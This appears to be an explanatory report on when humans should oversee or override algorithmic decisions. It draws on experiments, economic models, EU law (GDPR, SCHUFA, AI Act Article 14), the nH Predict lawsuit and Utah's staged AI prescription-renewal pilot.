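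Telling people more about a program does not reliably help them judge it. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) reports an experiment in which 175 adults followed wrong advice even on tasks they usually got right alone. When they were given details of the program's data, design and performance, they followed both correct and incorrect advice more often. Allegheny's program showed workers only a score. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

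### Combinations against the better of the two

A meta-analysis can show whether bail and child welfare are typical settings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

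They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, divided by the usual spread of individual results. If test scores typically differ from their average by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So when the AI was the better of the two, adding a person usually made the results worse.

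| Type of result | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open answers) | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and is not statistically significant, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts an AI can take over, such as the boilerplate in a document. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

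One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were 55 per cent accurate and the two together 69 per cent. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate at classifying birds, but people reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Bail judges resemble the people who judged hotel reviews, since most predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm did.

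Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative systems, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

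The update found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to dividing the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks, but the two were about equal on creation tasks. Creation therefore remains the more promising area for combining them, though there is still too little evidence to establish a gain.

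These averages probably understate what specialists can add. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that many experiments give untrained online workers a task that requires expertise, or give people no information that the machine lacks. Expertise and extra information are the main reasons for having a person override a machine, and the hotline workers had both.

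### How authority affects effort

All these studies take people's effort as given, but effort may depend on who has authority. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this link mathematically. It adapts an earlier model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a boss and a subordinate each have a chance of discovering which project is best.

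Suppose a manager and an AI both assess candidates for a job at a firm. The manager's preferred candidate would give her a benefit b and be worth αB to the firm. The firm's preferred candidate would be worth B to the firm but give the manager only βb, where α and β are both fractions. Choosing without information about the candidates could be so harmful that the firm and the manager would both rather hire nobody.

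The firm first gives either the manager or the AI the right to decide. The manager then chooses how hard to work. Her effort, e, equals her probability of finding out who the candidates really are, and more effort costs her more. The AI finds out with probability E, its reliability, at no extra cost. Whichever one lacks authority reports its findings to the other, which then decides.

If the manager has authority, she hires her favourite when she has learned enough and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion, if it has one. The firm's expected payoff is

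eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If the AI has authority, its choice comes first, and the manager's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing. The firm's payoff is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the manager has authority, she gains b by finding her favourite but gives up the Eβb she could expect from the AI's suggestion, so her effort is worth (1 − Eβ)b. Without authority, her effort helps her only if the AI fails, so it is worth (1 − E)b. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has authority. In both cases, she works less when the AI is more reliable.

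If α = 0.9, β = 0.2, B = 100, b = 1 and the cost of effort is e²/2, the manager's effort is 1 − 0.2E with authority and 1 − E without it.

| AI reliability (E) | Effort if the manager decides | Firm's payoff if the manager decides | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 90.0 | 1.00 | 90.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 86.0 | 0.50 | 72.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 88.4 | 0.20 | 83.6 |
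| 0.95 | 0.81 | 91.0 | 0.05 | 95.2 |

When the AI's reliability is 0.50, the firm does better leaving authority with the manager than giving it to the AI, even though she picks her own favourite. It would do better still with no AI, because the AI's help is worth less than the effort it discourages. With these numbers, the firm gains from adopting the AI only when its reliability passes about 0.89, and it should then give the AI authority.

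Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this trade-off. A *replacement* AI is reliable enough to decide, and an *augmentation* AI advises a person whose effort hardly falls as the AI improves. An *unreliable* AI has authority, but the firm deliberately keeps it less reliable than it could be so that people keep working. An *antagonistic* AI advises a person who has authority, and its suggestions are biased against that person's interests, which gives them a reason to find a better answer.

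In the model, a manager who has learned nothing accepts the AI's suggestion, so she keeps formal authority but loses real authority. The model is a theory without data, and it leaves out professional pride and fear of blame. In its basic version, the AI either finds the right answer or gives none. That version therefore leaves out the need to check a program that confidently gives a wrong score, as Allegheny's did.

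A newer model does include checking. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker can do a task, pass it to an AI, or pass it on and check the result. Suppose the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. If the worker catches a share φ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate is

0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75.

The worker must catch at least 38 per cent of the errors to do as well as when working alone. However, checking takes effort and the employer bears part of the loss from a mistake, so a worker may rationally pass work on without checking it. Huang and colleagues prove that a very small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all. A slow decline in people's skills could therefore cause an organisation's oversight to collapse suddenly.

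### When to keep an override

The evidence supports keeping an override where people have relevant information that the system lacks, time to use it, and a goal that the system's prediction only partly captures. The case for an override is weakest where a person reads the same file as the algorithm and predicts the same outcome less accurately, as most of the bail judges did. On average, the results of experiments in which AI outperforms people working alone also weaken the case for an override.

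Overrides can also protect against faults in a tool, and an organisation can estimate how much that protection is worth. For example, if overrides add 2 units of harm per 100 cases while the tool works properly and prevent 10 units per 100 while it is faulty, they reduce harm overall only when the tool is faulty more than one-sixth of the time. For rarer faults, automatic checks may be a better safeguard. In Allegheny, software that counted how often each input was zero could have raised an alarm. Workers corrected individual cases, but this did not repair the program.

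Reserving the override for people who use it well is impractical in most organisations, since even hundreds of cases per judge were too few to identify which judges did. Restricting the grounds for overriding is easier. A court could let judges depart from a recommendation because of a documented fact that the algorithm did not use, and discourage departures based on facts the algorithm already counted. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail.

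Making overrides harder also has drawbacks. Allegheny's rule that a supervisor must approve some overrides may have led workers to accept wrong flags, and in Athey and colleagues' model a person with less authority makes less effort. A court or agency that restricts overrides should therefore track what happens when people wanted to depart from the recommendation and could not. European Union law requires that people be able to override certain systems, so organisations there cannot always choose whether to allow overrides.

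## European law: when a human must be involved

Two main European Union laws restrict what organisations may leave to machines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lenders, employers and public bodies have had to follow since 2018, limits decisions about individuals that software takes alone. The AI Act of 2024 will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, but its oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

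### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions for this right: there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan meets the last condition, while a film recommendation does not.

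GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that qualifies for an exception can therefore let software refuse loans, as long as an employee reconsiders a case when the applicant asks.

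Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank might seem able to avoid it by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software recommends. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The British data protection authority says that Article 22 can still apply after a human has "rubber-stamped" a decision, and European guidance requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. Some of this guidance adds that a decision should count as automated if people agree with the software too often.

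The rate of agreement is a poor test of whether a person is really reviewing the decisions, however. Suppose software recommends refusing 100 loans and a clerk confirms 98. She may have read none of the files, or she may have read them all and found two mistakes. A bank could tell the difference by planting some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many she catches. A quota of disagreements would only encourage clerks to override recommendations to meet it, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made the results worse.

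### SCHUFA: who took the decision?

In Germany, a lender refused a man credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the man asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the deletion of data. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about him, because the lender had decided independently.

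If that argument had succeeded, the man might have had nobody to question, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA had not officially decided anything.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so in practice SCHUFA made the decision, although the lender had formal authority over the loan.

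The CJEU did not say how strong the reliance must be. Its test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score may be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another weighs it against an applicant's savings and income. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

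### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act applies to the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable the overseers to do the following:

| The overseer must be able to | Example at a bank that uses credit scores |
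|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that scores are unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise-looking score is easy to accept without checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 620 means a 5 or a 15 per cent risk of default |
| Decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output | Grant a loan despite a low score |
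| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt all automatic refusals after a data fault |

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rules therefore require more than the power to overrule the system, which the operator of Uber's test car had.

The provision on automation bias requires the maker only to help overseers remain aware of the bias. The maker does not have to show that overseers resist it. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

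Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using software to pick out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can do great harm.

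The value of a second person depends on how independent the two checks are. If each checker wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 9 per cent. If the second checker always follows the first, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Two people may also make the same mistake because both trust the software. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

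None of these duties applies yet, so there is no record of how well overseers perform under Article 14. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards and guidance before they had to comply.

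### nH Predict and the doctor's signature

A dispute in the United States shows how hard it can be to establish who has real authority when a qualified person signs every decision. The dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients. The program's owner, naviHealth, has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth Group since 2020 and manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public health insurance for older and disabled Americans.

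Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, investigated the program using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Case managers at naviHealth assembled the records and could ask for a longer stay, but only a doctor could refuse further care. In 2022 the company set managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the program's estimates, and in 2023 it tightened this to less than 1 per cent.

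The target applied to all of a manager's patients together. If the program estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101. A manager who obtained ten extra days for one patient would have to cut a total of nine days from the others' stays. Former managers said that the company refused most of their requests for longer stays and that they could lose their jobs for missing the target. When staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

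One patient, Frances Walter, was 85 and had shattered her shoulder. The program predicted she could leave after 16.6 days, and on the 17th her insurer, a client of naviHealth, stopped paying. Medical notes showed she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

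Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The two surviving claims rest on the insurance contract, which said that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court must now decide whether the company kept that promise.

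The patients also allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials were reversed on appeal. The court assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether the case could continue. Even if the figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, which may have been the least justified.

UnitedHealth rejects the central accusation. It says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. Only naviHealth's doctors, who number about 122, can deny care, and they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The program helps staff and families plan for the patient's discharge. It also helps coordinators decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although they remain responsible for the schedule.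 The company told STAT that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures and did not determine any individual patient's care.

In both accounts, a doctor signs each denial, so the signature cannot settle the dispute. If denials clustered around the dates the program predicted, that would not prove much either, because coordinators used those predictions to schedule the reviews at which denials happened. Better evidence would be how often doctors extended care for patients who were sicker than the program had assumed.

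The court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, may bring out some of the relevant evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it assessed and paid the staff involved, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the program. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth supplied staff and procedures as well as software, so the increase does not show how much the program itself contributed.

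The court has not ruled on whether the program made the decisions. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

### Green's objection: rules that make bad systems acceptable

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

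Green first argues that people cannot do what these rules ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage organisations to add a person who changes nothing, and letting people override algorithms helps little because they do it badly. The documents that ask for meaningful oversight generally state that people should be free to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But in the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. People also gave more weight to whatever factors the algorithm emphasised, often without realising it.

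The second claim is that ineffective oversight makes governments more willing to use flawed systems. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replies that the program is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

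Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to introduce a system known to be inaccurate on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

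Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, which is how Green sees police facial recognition. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The algorithm could largely take over if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People alone should decide if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In other cases people would make the decision by default, and the algorithm could assist them only if research showed that it helped.

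An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to test it, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would do the job. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system before the agency could use it. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it does not call for such experiments.

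Testing the overseers is the most useful part of the proposal, since it would measure how well oversight works instead of assuming that it does. But laboratory tests can miss what professionals know about real cases, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many of their program's errors. The proposal also requires agencies to justify using an algorithm even where the existing human decisions are poor. Green answers that agencies can improve those decisions in other ways, but this is less convincing when the alternatives are slow or expensive and people are being harmed in the meantime.

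### Someone to appeal to

Most of Green's evidence concerns whether human involvement makes decisions more accurate. A defender of human involvement can accept that evidence and still want a person involved so that people can contest a decision and hold someone accountable for it.

To contest a decision, people need someone who will listen to facts the system did not consider and who has the power to change the result. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home shortly after the 15 days an algorithm had predicted, while she still could not put weight on the leg. She lost two appeals before a judge ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. By then her bill had reached almost $40,000.

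Her case supports human review but also shows how much it demands of the person affected. As Green points out, a right to human intervention after a decision relies on the person harmed to invoke it, and that person may lack the time, money or knowledge to do so. This review also needs someone other than the overseer in Article 14. An independent person who examines one disputed case in depth may do better than an employee who confirms hundreds of recommendations a day.

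The lawsuit over nH Predict gives some support to the argument from accountability. The patients' contract claims survived because the company had promised that people would make the decisions. A named human decision-maker can therefore give people a legal claim against an organisation, provided that the organisation answers for the failure itself rather than blaming its staff.

### Should some decisions stay with people however good the machine?

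The philosopher Scott Robbins raises an objection to automation that better oversight would not resolve. In *What machines shouldn't do*, he argues that people trying to keep machines under meaningful human control have not first decided what machines should be doing. He holds that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines.

An evaluative output is a judgement about what is good, bad or acceptable, rather than a description or a prediction. Whether a patient can walk 50 feet is a matter of fact, and whether she will fall in the next month is a prediction that events will confirm or refute. Whether it is acceptable to send her home to an empty flat is an evaluation. No later event shows that the answer was correct, so it is unclear what it would mean to call a machine 90 per cent accurate at such judgements. Comparing its answers with those of a panel of people would only measure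 agreement with the panel. Another argument, based on respect, is that a person facing a grave decision should have it made by someone who can understand what it means to them.

The main reply, which Cox (2026) calls the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, is that the principles people invoke in favour of human decisions really support a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. A patient wants an insurer to consider her circumstances, treat her like others in her position and give reasons. If a machine did all this more reliably than a tired doctor with hundreds of files, insisting on the doctor would harm the interests those principles are meant to protect. The reply is strong where people agree on what makes a decision better, but weaker for evaluations, because someone must first choose the standard for comparing the doctor with the machine.

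Often people can choose that standard and leave the prediction to a machine. Suppose a bank earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 10 on a default. It should lend when the risk of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If it also counts 1 unit of harm to each reliable borrower it turns away, the limit rises to 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. People have to decide whether to count that harm, even though software can estimate the risk.

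This division works less well when the right weights vary from case to case. A patient who lives alone, or whose family cannot give her intravenous medicine at home, has more to lose from an early discharge. The insurer could write rules for those two situations but, like the facility managers who set limits for the learned cooling controller, would struggle to list every such situation in advance.

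## Utah: an AI allowed to renew prescriptions in stages

European law describes what an overseer must be able to do, but not when people have seen enough of a system to stop checking every case. The US state of Utah has tried to settle that in a contract that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, at first only after a doctor approves each one and later without that approval. The aim is to prevent patients from missing doses because renewals are slow, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

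### What the state waived

Normally only licensed professionals may authorise a prescription. The Utah Code allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which permits a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign.

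Both parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and it lasts 12 months. Under the agreement, the division takes no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, and does not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. Other laws still apply, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

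The original list had 192 medicines for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances, drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them. The list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

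That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The same memo names metformin and statins among the drugs for which lab results can inform a renewal, and both are on the list. It also proposes that Doctronic have current results on file before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots.

### From request to pharmacy

A renewal runs as follows:

1. The patient creates an account, learns that they are dealing with an AI and proves their identity through an outside service.
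2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription.
4. A chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
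6. The prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. In the first phase, a doctor must approve it before it goes.

The software must escalate a case if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, if the information conflicts, if the case exceeds a set complexity threshold, or if the patient's condition suggests the medicine may be harming them. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient needs an in-person or video appointment.

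Much depends on what the patient tells the chatbot, because Surescripts records what pharmacies have dispensed. It may not show that a hospital has just stopped a drug, or that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. The office considered requiring access to full medical records, but this could have excluded people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22 per cent of Utah's adults. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer to fetch the records or arrange a free video appointment, and note why patients decline.

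The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. The comparison is fair, because without the AI a renewal would not always get a careful review. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

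### The three phases

The contract sets out how doctors are to step back.

| Phase | Renewals covered | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent each month, afterwards |

Doctors are involved in renewal decisions in phase one. From phase two, the software can approve renewals without a doctor, though a pharmacist can still question a renewal before handing over the medicine.

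Press accounts of the phases differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) described a 10 per cent sample in phase two and random checks in phase three. But under the contract, doctors review every prescription in phase two, and state officials confirmed in April that a clinician would check these prescriptions soon after they were issued. The 10 per cent sample is therefore the random check in phase three.

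According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines leaves separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the groups match those classes, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave phase one. Under the new rule, successful renewals of blood pressure tablets don't count towards moving antidepressants out of phase one.

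The office must also approve each group's move to phase two. The contract lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so doctors had made the final decision throughout the pilot's first year. The agreement's first term ended that month, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

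### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The first doctor to review the renewal recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. Doctors judged 31 per cent of the escalations overcautious. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases.

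At these rates, the AI recommended 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepted about 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the other 65. A second doctor would have approved about 43 of those, leaving 22 that neither would have renewed on the information they had. Doctors considered about 87 of the 280 escalations unnecessary.

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second opinion could only raise the score. If two doctors each objected at random to 9 per cent of renewals, at least one would approve 99 per cent of them, but both would approve only 83 per cent. The objections in Utah do not look random, however. The second doctor shared about a third of them, so some probably reflected real gaps in the information.

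According to slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about ordinary differences of judgement, but the doctors judged renewals using the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot a recent hospital stay, the AI and two doctors could all agree and still be wrong.

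Evidence of harm or benefit is limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

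There was less evidence before the launch. Doctronic relied mainly on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed.

### What a review can prove

If doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, they can rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That rate would mean 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The limit comes from the chance of finding no serious errors, which is (1 − p)²⁵⁰ if the true error rate is p, and which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.2 per cent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

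| Cases checked without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | What remains of 250 if the company changes the AI after case 200 |
| 250 | 1.2% | Phase one, as first agreed |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Phases one and two together |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | What it takes to rule out more than 1 error in 10,000 |

The calculation assumes that the doctors recognise every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. It also applies to the group as a whole, not to each drug in it. If one drug accounts for 2 per cent of the renewals in its group, doctors will see it about five times in 250, and five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate for that drug as high as 45 per cent. Counting by group is safer than counting in total, but it can still miss a dangerous drug that few people take.

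Phase three has a different weakness, which is that doctors check only a sample of renewals and the sample can miss every dangerous one. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 renewals are dangerous and doctors check a random 10 per cent. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the doctors have about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. That chance drops to about 40 per cent if they check only the contract's minimum of 5 per cent, or if they check 10 per cent but recognise only half of the dangerous renewals they see.

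On average, the larger sample includes one of the ten errors, and the patient may have taken the medicine before anyone finds it. A single error is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because one error in 1,000 checked cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

A random sample is better for detecting broad changes, such as a fall in agreement from 91 to 80 per cent. To find rare harm, the state could have doctors check every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest. The office's May memo proposes a step towards this for drugs that prevent clots. Patients would answer questions about bleeding before renewing, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also see a doctor at about day 90.

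### How correction can hide a decline

The doctors who make phase one safe can also make the AI look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking" and separates an AI's raw competence from the quality of the work after someone has corrected it. If r is the share of cases the AI gets right and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the corrected quality is

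r + (1 − r) × c.

In Azevedo's example, an AI is right 66.7 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors. The corrected work is right 90 per cent of the time, which makes the AI look 35 per cent more competent than it is.

Suppose that an AI's renewals are sound 98 per cent of the time and a doctor catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. Patients then get a sound decision 99.6 per cent of the time. If an update cuts the AI's accuracy to 90 per cent, patients still get a sound decision 98 per cent of the time. An official who tracked only the decisions that reached patients would see 20 bad renewals per 1,000. If the doctor stopped checking because of that figure, 100 bad renewals per 1,000 would reach patients.

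Azevedo's remedy is to base an AI's authority on how it performs before people correct its decisions. Utah collects this evidence by requiring Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI's recommendations. The absence of serious incidents, however, reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors, so it cannot show that the doctors are no longer needed.

Even the agreement rate can mislead, because automation bias among the doctors would raise it. Planting errors, as suggested for the bank's loan clerk, would show whether the doctors are checking the AI's decisions.

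The same model gives the smallest share of cases that a reviewer must check before release to reach a target accuracy. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, a doctor catches 80 per cent of its errors and the target is 99 per cent, the share is 0.01/(0.02 × 0.8), or 63 per cent. A 10 per cent sample would fall far short even if doctors checked it before the prescriptions went out. Azevedo supports the theory with simulations and a reconstructed workflow, not data from a clinic, and real reviewers do not catch a fixed share of errors, though the basic arithmetic needs few assumptions.

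### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because someone must check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

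The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share the pilot's data and to involve the board more in future.

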